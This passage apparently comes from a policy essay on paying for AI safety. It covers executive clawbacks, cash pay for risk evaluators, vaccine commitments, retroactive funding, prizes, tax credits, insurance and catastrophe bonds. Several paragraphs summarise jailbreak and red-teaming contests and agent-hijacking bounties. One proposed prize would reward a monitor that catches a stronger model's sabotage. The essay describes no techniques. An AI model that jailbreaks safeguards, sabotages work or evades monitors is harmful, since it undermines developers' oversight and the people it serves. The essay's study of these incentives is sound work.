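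Congress has tried to close the gap. In June 2023 a Senate committee voted 21–2 for a bill that would have let the FDIC recover two years of bonuses and stock profits after a bank failure (Hirschler, 2023), but it never became law. Fourteen senators from both parties introduced another version in March 2026. It would require the FDIC to seek all or part of three years' pay from executives of failed banks with at least $10 billion in assets (*Senators reintroduce bill to ‘claw back’ bank executive pay*, ABA Banking Journal, 2026). A House bill would go back two years. Neither appears to have passed by early December.

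### What managers did about clawbacks

Before the American rule took effect, many companies had adopted clawbacks voluntarily, so researchers could study what happened to their accounts. A study summarised by HKUST (2012), a Hong Kong university, found that companies were less likely to misstate their accounts after adopting a clawback. The study concluded that the clawback caused the improvement and was not just a signal from companies that were already honest. deHaan, Hodge and Shevlin (2013), in *Does Voluntary Adoption of a Clawback Provision Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, also found an improvement.

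Both results have the same weakness. Researchers learn of a misstatement when a company corrects it, and a clawback gives managers a reason not to correct it. Fewer corrections could therefore mean that companies made fewer errors or that they hid them better, as with near misses.

*Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, by Chan, Chen and colleagues, found that after companies adopted clawbacks, some managers moved to a kind of manipulation that clawbacks do not cover. They made fewer accounting adjustments that raise reported profits but risk a later correction, such as assuming that more customers will pay their bills. Instead, they made more cuts to useful spending such as research, which raise the year's profit while leaving the accounts accurate. Profits and share performance improved for a while, but the trend reversed after three years. The shift was stronger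 in fast-growing companies and in those whose shareholders focused on short-term earnings, according to a summary in the National Law Review.

This is probably the most important warning for AI, because a manager can cut spending on safety testing without falsifying anything. A fast-growing developer with only an accounting clawback could end up with more accurate accounts but less safety testing.

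Early evidence on the compulsory rule is more favourable. Leeds School of Business' *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (2025) describes a working paper by Dambra, Pawliczek and Schonberger. The paper uses data from 2019 to 2024 to compare companies that first adopted a clawback because of the rule with companies that already had one. The new adopters hired more accountants and paid higher audit fees. Their chief executives' pay did not rise, and they did not make it less dependent on performance, although Schonberger had expected them to.

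So a penalty that almost nobody has paid still seems to have led companies to spend more on preventing errors. The sum recovered can be small even when the error is large, as when Macy's, a department store chain, recovered $600,000 after misclassifying more than $150 million of delivery costs. But accounting errors are well suited to such a rule, because a company knows which staff could prevent them and auditors check the accounts every year. It is also too early to know whether the extra accountants have reduced misreporting, because errors often take years to surface.

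### Safety and pay at AI companies

There is little public evidence that AI developers defer or reclaim pay on safety grounds. Developers listed on American exchanges must have the accounting clawback, but it does not cover the safety of their models.

After hackers broke into its systems, Microsoft announced in May 2024 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in meeting its security plans and milestones. Later that year Satya Nadella, the chief executive, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus because of the security failures, and he received about $5.2 million instead of $10.7 million. The board had not yet paid the bonus, so it did not need to claw anything back. Pay tied to milestones rewards leaders for carrying out the company's plan, which is useful only if the plan is good. The arrangement also concerns attacks on Microsoft and its customers, not harm that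 an AI model might do.

Public companies that link executives' pay to AI mostly reward using more of it. *AI in Incentive Plans*, by Haggerty of the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer, reports on a review of about 2,500 annual shareholder documents filed in 2026. Only 58 companies, or 2%, took AI into account in executives' incentive pay, and about seven of those had a specific AI measure. Most rewarded adoption, new capabilities or wider changes to the business. One industrial company replaced an environmental and social target with a target for AI use, worth roughly 5% of the annual bonus. A few companies included some oversight, such as setting guidelines for AI use and managing the risks. The review covers public companies of every kind, most of which use AI but do not develop it, so it cannot show how a frontier developer pays the people who approve its launches.

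The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine leading AI companies on 37 indicators, none of which is specifically about pay. The four indicators on governance and accountability cover company structure and the treatment of whistleblowers. The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approach certain danger levels. Tying bonuses to a company's own safety commitments would do little if executives could rewrite the commitments first.

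A rule like Britain's would give a developer's board more options. After the Hugging Face break-in, such a rule would have let OpenAI freeze the unpaid bonuses of the managers responsible while it investigated. OpenAI could then have cut those bonuses for a failure of risk management, even if the company had lost nothing. But OpenAI would still have decided whether to cut them, and the British experience suggests that the cuts might not have reached the most senior people.

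### Cash or shares for risk evaluators

AI companies already defer much of their pay in one sense, because staff receive it largely as shares spread over several years. A catastrophe would probably make those shares worthless, which gives staff some reason to prevent one. But cancelling a launch would also lower the share price. In 2024 some people concerned about AI risk argued that paying in shares therefore creates an extreme conflict of interest for the staff who judge whether a model is safe, and that companies should pay those staff in cash.

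To illustrate how strong the conflict can be, suppose an evaluator holds $2 million in shares and finds a problem. Reporting it would delay a launch and cut the share price by 10%, costing the evaluator $200,000. Staying silent would add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe that wiped out the shares, an expected loss of $20,000. The evaluator would therefore expect to lose ten times as much by reporting as by staying silent. Reporting would be the better financial choice only if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than ten percentage points.

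Paying evaluators in cash rather than shares should be affordable. One participant in the 2024 debate estimated that large AI companies paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in shares. Replacing those shares with cash would cost about $17 million a year for a team of 30 evaluators, compared with nearly $600 million for 1,000 employees.

The main reply was that evaluators should have the same stake as everyone else. A warning is more believable from someone who will lose money by giving it, and colleagues may listen more readily to a person they see as one of their own. A shared stake matters more if the usual failure is that executives ignore warnings, and cash matters more if it is that evaluators never give them. The person who set out this reply still favoured cash on balance. Another participant objected that a company should act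 on its evaluators' estimate of the risk, ideally under rules fixed in advance, regardless of their loyalty or sacrifice.

The potential loss that makes a warning believable also makes warnings rarer. An evaluator with $200,000 to lose will report only the problems that seem worth losing it over, so the company may not hear uncertain warnings at all. Those are often the most useful, because there is still time to investigate.

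A fixed cash salary removes the reward for silence but gives an evaluator no financial reason to look hard. One suggestion was to pay evaluators nothing until strong evidence proved them right, then pay them a huge prize. That would exclude capable people who need a salary, and someone working unpaid may be getting money elsewhere, perhaps from a person who wants a particular answer. A company could instead pay a normal cash salary, hold back part of it for several years, and cancel that part if a later incident exposed a danger that the evaluator had noticed but not reported.

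## The record of prizes and repayable subsidies

A payment made afterwards can reward a checkable result, such as a new testing method or a flaw found in a model, or it can reward a period without harm. Prizes suit checkable results because an invention rarely appears unless somebody has done the work, whereas even careless firms nearly always collect a reward for a period without harm.

A prize pays only for the invention, however. Developers might praise a new testing method and never use it. One large vaccine scheme dealt with this by paying for each dose that a country bought.

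### A promise to buy vaccines

In an advance market commitment, donors promise to top up the price of a product that doesn't yet exist or that too few people can afford. *Advance Market Commitments*, by Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), reviews the first big trial. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries.

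Companies competed for ten-year contracts to supply the vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose. Poor countries needed an estimated 200 million doses a year, and each company's share of the fund matched the share of that need it promised to supply. GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year at first, or 15%, which entitled them to $225 million each on top of the price. The fund paid this as a subsidy on the first doses sold.

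Under a simple subsidy per dose, a company with no rivals could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, only more slowly. Tying the money to promised capacity solved this problem. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) explain in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* that the deeper purpose is to protect companies from hard bargaining. Once a company has built its factory, buyers can push the price so low that the company never recovers the cost, and a company that expects this will build too little.

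By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were distributing the vaccine. Companies have since immunised more than 150 million children through the scheme, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. But Kremer and colleagues don't credit the commitment with saving all of those lives, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Vaccines for the strains found in poor countries were already in late trials in 2007, so the money mainly paid for factories and faster delivery.

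The three economists' best evidence is a comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same international body bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. The two vaccines may have differed in other ways, and all three economists had helped to design the scheme. Outside reviewers in *Unjournal Evals* wanted further checks on the estimates.

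An AI safety tool could fit this model if buyers could test it. For example, a government might promise a subsidy for each data centre that installs a device showing what its chips are doing. Payment would depend on installation and use, which inspectors can check.

### Paying for work already done

An advance market commitment requires a sponsor that can describe the product in advance. Retroactive funding removes that requirement because the buyer promises to pay later for whatever turned out to be useful, on the principle that people agree more easily about the past than about the future.

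Optimism, which runs networks that process transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, has tried this on the largest scale. It paid people, mostly in its own digital token, OP, for work that had helped the project. The table draws on records from Optimism, Gitcoin (a funding platform), Open Source Observer (which analyses the voting data) and Cervone's *Opening up the ballot box (RF5 edition)*.

| Round | Sum | Recipients | How judges voted |
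|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2021) | $1 million | 58 | 22 judges voted on projects |
| 3 (2023) | 30 million OP, about $90 million | 501 | 146 judges faced 644 projects |
| 4 (2024) | 10 million OP | 230 | 108 judges voted on 16 measures of impact |
| 5 (2024) | 8 million OP | 79 | Judges voted within categories, grouped by expertise |

Agreeing on the value of past work proved harder than expected. In *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2021) gave the example of a Chinese-language website. To judge it, someone had to read Chinese, know the local community and understand the technology, and practically none of the 22 judges could do all three. Adding specialists would help, but only a few judges would then understand any one project, and they would often be friends of the people they were judging.

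The third round turned into a popularity contest, according to *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding*. A project needed 17 votes to receive anything, so borderline projects campaigned for votes. In the fifth round, judges gave most projects similar amounts. A small project might get 1–2% of the money and a large one 3–5%, so a large team could have earned 5–10% by splitting its work into five entries. In the fourth round, judges voted on measures of impact, which was easier and produced bigger differences between awards, but the measures missed quality. Optimism's *Retro Funding 4* reports that judges in that round rated their satisfaction with the results at 4.8 out of 7.

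Safety research would present the same difficulties. Few people can judge a new way of interpreting a model's internal workings, and many of them work for the companies or know the researchers.

It is also unclear whether the rewards changed what anyone did. In 2024 the scheme paid about 20 million OP to more than 400 builders, and Optimism's *Retro Funding 2025* concedes that there was too little evidence that this had caused significant growth. Several leading recipients said they could not rely on the money because they could not predict the amounts or dates. One of them, a maker of developer tools, said rounds were too infrequent.

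According to its *Guide to Season 9* (2026), Optimism paused its reward programme in early 2026 for at least 12 months and planned to propose another use for some or all of the roughly 775 million OP it had reserved. In June it also suspended the assembly whose members had judged the rounds (*Governance Update #12*). Anyone who had worked for two years in the hope of a reward in 2026 had no claim to one. An independent custodian with binding instructions would have protected them better than a reserve that the sponsor could redirect.

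Retroactive funding has another weakness that matters for safety. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* notes that it can reward but not penalise. Suppose a tool has a 90% chance of being worth $1 million to the public and a 10% chance of doing $20 million of damage. On average it does $1.1 million more harm than good. A developer who expects $1 million for success and no penalty for damage would still release it.

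### AI safety prizes and bounties

Early prizes for AI safety mostly paid for ideas. The first AI Alignment Prize, at the end of 2017, split $15,000 among six of about 40 entrants. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, asked for ways to make a model reveal what it knows even if it could hide it. The center received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but nobody solved the problem. The Inverse Scaling Prize, held the same year, had a goal that was easier to check, which was to find tasks at which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The judges gave 11 of the 99 entries the lowest award and awarded none of the larger prizes in the $250,000 fund.

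Most of the recent money has gone to people who find flaws. A jailbreak gets a model to answer questions it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works on a range of them. For Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 people competed for a reward of up to $15,000 by spending more than 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions with one technique. Nobody succeeded, and even one full award would have come to less than $5 per hour of participants' time.

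That failure is real evidence of safety because people were trying to cause the bad outcome, whereas a quiet year might only mean that nobody tried. But a technique had to work on all ten questions to win, and Willison, a software developer, objected that one that worked on only some of them would also have revealed a worrying gap. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a version that Anthropic opened to the public in February 2025, in which four teams got through all eight questions and shared $55,000.

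Other contests drew more entrants. In August 2025, OpenAI offered $500,000 to people who found new weaknesses in one of its open models, according to Infosecurity Magazine. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that more than 5,900 participants joined. In a contest run by the company Gray Swan and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the ten leading entrants broke the safeguards of AI agents 8,955 times between them. They earned about $53,700, which came to only $6 per break because flaws were so easy to find.

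Companies' permanent bounties have paid much less. In March 2026 OpenAI started a public bounty for safety problems that aren't ordinary security bugs, with a maximum of $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. Within days it had rewarded two reports, compared with 417 under the older security bounty, DIGIT found. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reported later that year that the total had reached only six and that recent payments averaged $250, the minimum. The essay favors the explanation that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but adds that few people may know about the bounty or that OpenAI may define success too narrowly. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because OpenAI does not publish which reports it rejects.

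Under one of OpenAI's rules, someone who reports that an attacker's text can hijack a user's AI agent must be able to reproduce the behaviour at least half the time. This definition excludes flukes, but it also excludes an attack that works 10% of the time, even though such an attack has an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 attempts.

The largest rewards are for jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological weapons. OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak of this kind to $50,000 in July 2026, and Anthropic offers up to $35,000. Both programmes admit only approved applicants, who must sign a confidentiality agreement. Google's top AI reward is $20,000, and it doesn't pay for jailbreaks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) listed no programme at the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

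All these bounties reward outsiders. They give the developer useful information, but the developer's own stake barely changes when someone finds a flaw, and the developer decides whether the finding counts.

### Delaney's case for paying afterwards

In *AI safety prizes* (July 2026), Delaney argued that sponsors should pay for more safety research after it succeeds. In Delaney's view, prizes work best when nobody can predict the winner, judges can easily verify a solution and publicity adds to the attraction. They work badly when a sponsor sets the wrong target or when researchers need to share early results, since rivals have a reason to withhold their findings and may repeat each other's work.

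By these standards, the best candidates are ways of verifying how data centres use their computing power. A sponsor could promise to buy a set number of devices that let a data centre run existing AI models but not train new ones. Delaney thinks AI control, the containment of a model that may be hostile, could also support a prize. An entrant might have to use a weak model to build a monitor that catches a stronger model's sabotage at a stated rate. Delaney doubts that anyone could write a precise enough specification for alignment itself. A panel could still award billions of dollars for "solving alignment", but Delaney would rather reward progress along the way.

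Delaney also argues that AI investors may benefit from paying later, because someone whose money doubles before the prize falls due can pay twice as much for the same amount set aside today. One reader replied that this helps only if the sponsor earns a higher return than the researcher. If both can double their money in a year, the researcher values £2 million next year no more than £1 million now. The same problem of discount rates made delayed rewards so expensive for the example firm. Researchers who need salaries are likely to be even more impatient than companies, and Delaney accepts that many would need some money in advance.

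Other replies questioned whether large sums matter. Austin, a commenter in the forum discussion of *AI safety prizes*, said that sponsors underestimate the work of finding entrants and giving them quick feedback. He thought a blog's book review contest had found talent better than some very well-paid essay prizes, and he favoured an annual award valued mainly for its prestige. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) makes a similar case from the Baldrige award for quality in American business. The award carries no cash, and a government-commissioned analysis estimated its benefits at about 820 times its cost. Arbel also cites a workplace safety programme whose members have about half the usual injury rate, but workplaces that are already safe are the most likely to apply.

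In the boldest suggestion, a reader proposed rewarding people for "making things go well". Ten successive juries would each award $10 million for each of the ten years starting in 2027, for a total of $1 billion. Later juries could correct earlier ones, so a method that looked good in 2028 but failed in 2033 would stop winning awards. But each jury would have to decide who had prevented disasters that never happened, and Optimism's judges struggled to compare even software they could use.

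### Subsidies with conditions

A government that wants a developer to take care day to day, rather than invent something, is more likely to use a subsidy with conditions. The safest form for the government is one paid in arrears. AISI's *Grants* describes a fund that gives researchers £50,000 to £200,000 each, paid monthly after they report on agreed milestones. If the work stops, AISI stops paying and has nothing to recover. The reports show that researchers did the work they had planned, but not that it made anyone safer.

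Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories, companies received money as they reached milestones and must repay it if they materially expand their chipmaking in China within ten years, with exceptions for older technology. But later negotiations can remove such conditions. In August 2025 the government converted the unpaid part of Intel's award into shares. The deal also cancelled the clawback and profit-sharing terms attached to the $2.2 billion Intel had already received.

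Wisconsin did better by delaying payment until targets were met. In 2017 it promised the electronics company Foxconn up to $2.85 billion in tax credits for a factory that was supposed to employ 13,000 people. Foxconn missed its early targets and received no credits for the first two years, so the state did not have to sue to recover money. In 2021 the two sides cut the maximum to $80 million. Local governments lacked this protection because they had already spent heavily on land and roads. Two prominent cases can't show how often governments enforce such terms, but they fit the experience of banks, which cancel unpaid bonuses more readily than they reclaim paid ones.

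### Tax credits for safety research

Tax incentives would reach developers that don't apply for grants. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a tax credit for AI security research in its *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025). Axios (2025) reported that the credit would be worth 25% of the investment, and that companies would have to publish their findings and spend more than in the previous year.

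Lowering the cost of the effort with a credit can be far cheaper than increasing what the firm stands to lose. The example firm has $6 billion in assets, which makes the $100 million effort worth $60 million to it. A 25% credit would leave it paying $75 million, which is still too much. A 40% credit would cut its cost to $60 million, enough to make the effort worthwhile, and would use $40 million of public money. A reward for a clean record large enough to have the same effect has an expected cost of nearly $4 billion.

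The saving depends on the tax authority being able to tell safety work from other work. If the firm can claim $40 million for research it was doing anyway, it gets the credit whether or not it makes the effort, so the credit doesn't change its decision. Arbel accepts that safety and capability research are hard to separate, but argues that companies already have every reason to invest in capabilities and so would gain little by diverting a modest subsidy to them. But a company could more easily relabel an existing project as safety work, which wouldn't require moving any money.

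Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's *Racing to Safety* (2026) proposes recapture, a mechanism that takes tax benefits back from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work. It also proposes a credit for safety research and incentives for customers who buy secure AI products. The legal scholar Narotzki, reviewing an earlier draft, explains that recapture would apply if a company that had received the incentives had a significant safety failure. That draft also included tax surcharges for preventable risks.

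Recapture after a catastrophe would add almost nothing for the example firm. It would put another $40 million at stake, and one percentage point of that is $400,000. Recapture is more useful against false claims, if it takes back more than the company received. If auditors catch 20% of relabelled projects, a firm that falsely claims $40 million would have to repay at least $200 million when caught to remove the expected gain from cheating.

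Eyal-Cohen and Arbel model their tax credit on the one for rare-disease drugs. Companies have developed hundreds of these drugs since 1983, but a drug regulator decides whether each one works. Narotzki notes that AI safety has no comparable endpoint and that tax officials may lack the skill to judge the claims. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would begin with broad categories of spending and refine them later. This is a reasonable start, though companies would have a strong interest in keeping the categories broad.

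### A design for an escrowed safety subsidy

An escrowed subsidy could avoid some of these problems by paying for evidence of care at several dates. For the example firm, the subsidy has to add $40 million to the value of making the effort. In the design below, which uses invented pass rates, the legislature places $140 million with an independent custodian before the firm begins.

| When | Evidence | Careful firm passes | Careless firm passes | Payment |
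|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Inspectors repeat randomly chosen safety tests and get the reported results | 80% | 40% | $50 million |
| Year 1 | Outside testers find no serious flaw after a fixed number of hours | 90% | 50% | $50 million |
| Year 3 | Auditors find no concealed incidents | 95% | 70% | $40 million |

Each payment adds its size times the gap between the two pass rates. Discounted at the firm's 15% a year, the three payments add about $44 million, so the firm makes the effort. The state expects to pay about $117 million in today's money. This is a lot for $100 million of effort, but the effort prevents $500 million in expected harm. A careless firm could still expect to collect $73 million over the three years, which a refundable entry deposit would reduce.

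The year-one test is modelled on the bounties. It specifies the hours of attack a model must undergo, because otherwise a model that nobody had attacked would pass. The state pays the people who find flaws, so the firm can't decide which findings count. The year-three test penalises the firm for concealing incidents rather than for having them, since rewarding a low count of incidents would encourage staff to stop reporting them. To join, the firm must give inspectors access to its records for all three years.

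Three reviewers decide on each payment within 90 days. They are chosen at random from a list that excludes anyone with a financial interest in a developer. If they miss the deadline, a second panel decides, so neither side gains by stalling. Any money still in escrow after four years goes to independent safety research, so the government saves nothing by refusing a payment, and a later minister can't spend the fund on something else.

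Companies would probably focus their lobbying on the tests. Kremer and colleagues warn that companies press for specifications that favour their own products and exclude their rivals'. They add that once a government has set money aside for a target, officials care more about getting a product than about saving the money. They suggest letting several groups design schemes for different targets and compete for the funds. For AI, a legislature could also fix the tests before it knows which companies will apply, though there are so few large developers that it could easily guess which ones would.

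Politicians have their own reasons to relax the tests. A minister who announced the subsidy would be embarrassed if the country's best-known developer failed, and the benefits of strictness might appear only after the minister had left office. If that pressure makes the first two tests easier, so that a careless firm passes them 70% and 80% of the time, the three payments add only about $16 million to the value of making the effort. The example firm would then skip the effort and still expect to collect $103 million.

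## Insurance, catastrophe bonds and shared funds for AI developers

Several proposals would have insurers, investors or rival developers promise to pay for a catastrophe if the developer that caused it is judgment-proof, meaning it lacks the money to pay. The proposals use these groups because they could lose a great deal of their own money in a catastrophe, whereas a minister who lets a careless developer pass a safety test loses none.

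As with a surety's guarantee, money for victims does not by itself make a developer careful. The safety effort costs the example firm $100 million but is worth only $60 million to it. Outside money closes that $40 million gap only if the firm pays less for the money when it is careful, or if the providers can make the firm take care.

### The nuclear precedent

Supporters of these schemes often begin with the example of American nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the industry must pay after an accident and sets in advance who will pay. The figures in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

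| Source of money | Maximum for an accident at one reactor |
|---|---|
| Insurance that the owner buys for each site | $500 million |
| Payments from the owners of all 95 large reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| A 5% surcharge on those payments | $0.8 billion |
| Total, which is also the cap on the industry's liability | $16.3 billion |

Congress would decide whether to pay for any harm above the cap. In return for this limit, owners accept all liability for harm to the public and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. They make the shared payments only after an accident, and pay at most $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years.

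The shared payments give a careless owner little reason to improve. Suppose an accident at one reactor does $10 billion of damage. The insurer pays the first $500 million, and the owners split the remaining $9.5 billion equally, paying $100 million for each of the 95 reactors, including the one that failed. A precaution that cut the chance of this accident by one percentage point would save the careless owner $1 million in expected payments and save the other owners $94 million. A lower insurance premium would add little to this incentive, because the average premium for a site was only about $1.5 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

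The careless owner would also lose its reactor, and the other owners have a strong reason to watch it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) credits part of the industry's success at policing itself to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the power companies own jointly. But NEIL covers damage to the companies' own plants, not harm to the public.

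No accident has yet caused enough harm to require the shared payments. Three Mile Island, which led to the most claims, cost the insurers about $71 million. Damage from a worse accident could exceed the cap. The Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, but the cap for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares owners part of the cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims can count on being paid, and probably sooner than through ordinary lawsuits.

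An AI fund would have far fewer contributors. Five developers paying $158 million each would raise only $790 million. To raise $15 billion, each would have to pay $3 billion, so the example firm would lose half its assets because of a rival's mistake.

### The insurance that developers can buy

The nuclear scheme starts with $500 million of ordinary insurance for each site, but the largest AI developers seem unable to buy even that much. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. Specialist AI insurers offer each client at most $25 million to $50 million.

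Ordinary insurers are preparing to stop covering AI-related damage. In April 2026 The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude such damage from business policies. More than 60 insurers filed for these exclusions in 2026. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose its cover over an accusation alone. AIG has obtained the right to exclude AI but says it has no plans to do so. In July, 11 days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, the company that drafts standard American policies confirmed that it was working on exclusions for AI agents. Most current policies do not mention AI and probably still cover it.

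Insurers find it hard to see how their clients use AI. They also fear that a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, whereas insurance normally relies on most clients having no claim in a given year. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that these worries are exaggerated. They noted that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate AI insurance market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. That seems plausible for claims over a chatbot's bad advice, but Trout and colleagues estimate that catastrophic losses in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers, and that larger ones would be practically uninsurable without government help.

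The withdrawal matters most to businesses that use AI. It has little effect on the example firm's incentives, which a $300 million policy would barely change. Even if the insurer could see the safety effort and charged a fair price, the effort would cut the premium by only $3 million, making it worth $63 million to the firm. As with a surety, the insurer would have to cover $4 billion to close the gap.

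OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurance companies that a firm owns and funds itself. Such a captive, like a bond posted from the firm's own assets, does not increase the amount the firm can lose. Trout would therefore not let developers use such a captive to meet a legal insurance requirement.

### Whether insurers would demand care

Cyber insurance is the most relevant test of whether insurers make technology companies safer. CSIS reports that Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Josephine Wolff of Tufts University concluded in 2025 that it had largely failed to make them safer. Insurers competed by charging less and covering more. They asked for few security measures and enforced them inconsistently. They may also have helped finance attackers by routinely reimbursing ransoms.

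CSIS accepts this history but argues that cyber insurers never had shared incident data, common audit standards, or good ways to inspect a client's security. It wants governments to supply all three for AI, partly by licensing independent bodies to verify AI systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this licensing idea, sponsored the CSIS research. Schwarcz and Wolff agree about the lack of shared data, and want regulators to require standard incident reports instead of waiting for insurers to collect them.

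AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that licensed verifiers have no money at stake, and argues for compulsory liability insurance instead. It takes car insurance as its model. Car insurers pay for crashes, so they fund an institute that tests cars and want its results to be accurate.

Car insurers handle claims often and soon learn which safety features work, but an insurer of AI catastrophes might collect premiums for decades without a claim. Suppose it covers $4 billion of the harm the example firm could cause and charges $40 million, the fair price for a careful firm, without checking whether the firm is careful. If the firm is careless, the insurer should have charged $80 million, but it still has a 98% chance of keeping the premium and paying nothing. Like the fund manager with no skill, it looks successful until a disaster happens. A stricter insurer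 that charged careless firms $80 million would lose their business to the lenient one.

Insurers can try to price AI risks even without past losses. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This could help insurers estimate what a particular disaster would cost them. It would be less useful for estimating how much a developer's care lowers the odds of a disaster, and a premium rewards care only if it reflects that reduction.

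### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could supply the money through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors earn interest on the bond, but if a defined disaster occurs, they lose their money, which pays for the damage. Reti and Weil describe a version for AI developers in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). Investors put their money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly coupon, much like an insurance premium. The investors get their money back if the bond matures without an AI catastrophe.

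The coupon has to cover the loss that investors expect, plus a multiple of that loss because the risk is so uncertain. Reti and Weil estimate an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of four to six:

*2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%*.

If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support about $350 million of cover at a 14% coupon, or $500 million at 10%. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years if regulators made cover compulsory and investors gained confidence.

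At first, then, the bonds would be small compared with the harm. They would cover at most 1% of the example firm's $50 billion catastrophe. The House bill on AI incidents sets its threshold for a catastrophe at more than $1 billion of property damage, at least twice what the bonds would cover.

Even a small bond could encourage a developer to take care. The investors' money is at risk, so the developer gains from taking care only if doing so lowers the coupon it pays. Reti and Weil propose tying part of the coupon to a Catastrophic Risk Index, a standard score for each developer's safety practices that draws on the work of evaluators such as METR.

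Suppose the index showed without error whether the example firm had made the safety effort, and investors charged six times their expected loss, the middle of Reti and Weil's range. The effort cuts the yearly risk from about 0.4% to 0.2%, so the coupon would fall from 2.4% to 1.2%. On a bond of about $670 million, the firm would save $8 million a year, or $40 million over five years, which closes the gap if the cost of delay is ignored. An insurer that charged only its expected loss would have to cover $4 billion to have the same effect. The drawback is that the careful firm would pay $8 million a year for cover on which investors expected to lose about $1.3 million.

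A bond could also make the firm less careful about smaller accidents. The example firm would normally pay for an accident that caused $400 million of harm. If the bond covered that accident, investors would pay instead, and the firm's only cost would be a higher coupon later.

The choice of payment trigger affects both victims and developers' incentives. A court award is an accurate trigger, but victims might wait years for the money. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, would allow faster payment but might not correspond to real harm. Paying once AI losses across the industry pass a certain level avoids disputes about which company was responsible, but it spreads the cost of one developer's carelessness over the rest. Reti and Weil suggest combining the first two triggers, so that a measurable event moves the money into escrow and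 a court's finding of liability releases it.

Investors may not want these bonds, because an AI catastrophe would probably also bring down the price of AI shares, and they would lose money on both at once. Reti and Weil answer that investors could offset this by betting against technology shares. They add that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. The lack of buyers might also mean only that investors did not understand the product.

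Trout and colleagues expect catastrophe bonds to play a small part. Investors have to put up the whole sum in advance, which makes the cover expensive, and the bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover. Someone would still have to audit each developer before investors could price its bond.

### Letting developers write the trigger

A related proposal, for "AI risk bonds", lets each developer write its own trigger before it sells the bond. Accredited auditors rate the developer and the trigger, and investors decide how much interest to demand. In the proposal's economic model, investors treat the impact of an AI system as a random number with mean *μ* and spread *s*. They lose everything if the impact is as bad as a threshold *τ* or worse, and the probability of this is

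*1 ÷ (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))*.

The interest falls if investors expect better results (a higher *μ*). It also falls if they become less uncertain (a lower *s*), as long as they expect results better than the threshold. A developer could therefore pay less interest by explaining its system more fully, without changing the system.

Under the model used by the design's supporters, investors lose money whenever the trigger is met, so a narrower trigger should lower the interest they demand. The supporters expect it to raise the interest instead. If a developer raised its trigger from $1 billion of harm to $50 billion, its bond would be safer for investors and it would pay less interest, but the victims of a $20 billion disaster would get nothing. A regulator would have to decide which disasters the bonds must cover.

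### Making rivals liable

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes making the other leading developers pay any damages that the responsible developer cannot. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by factors such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. In the version Friedman thinks best avoids moral hazard, the others pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money.

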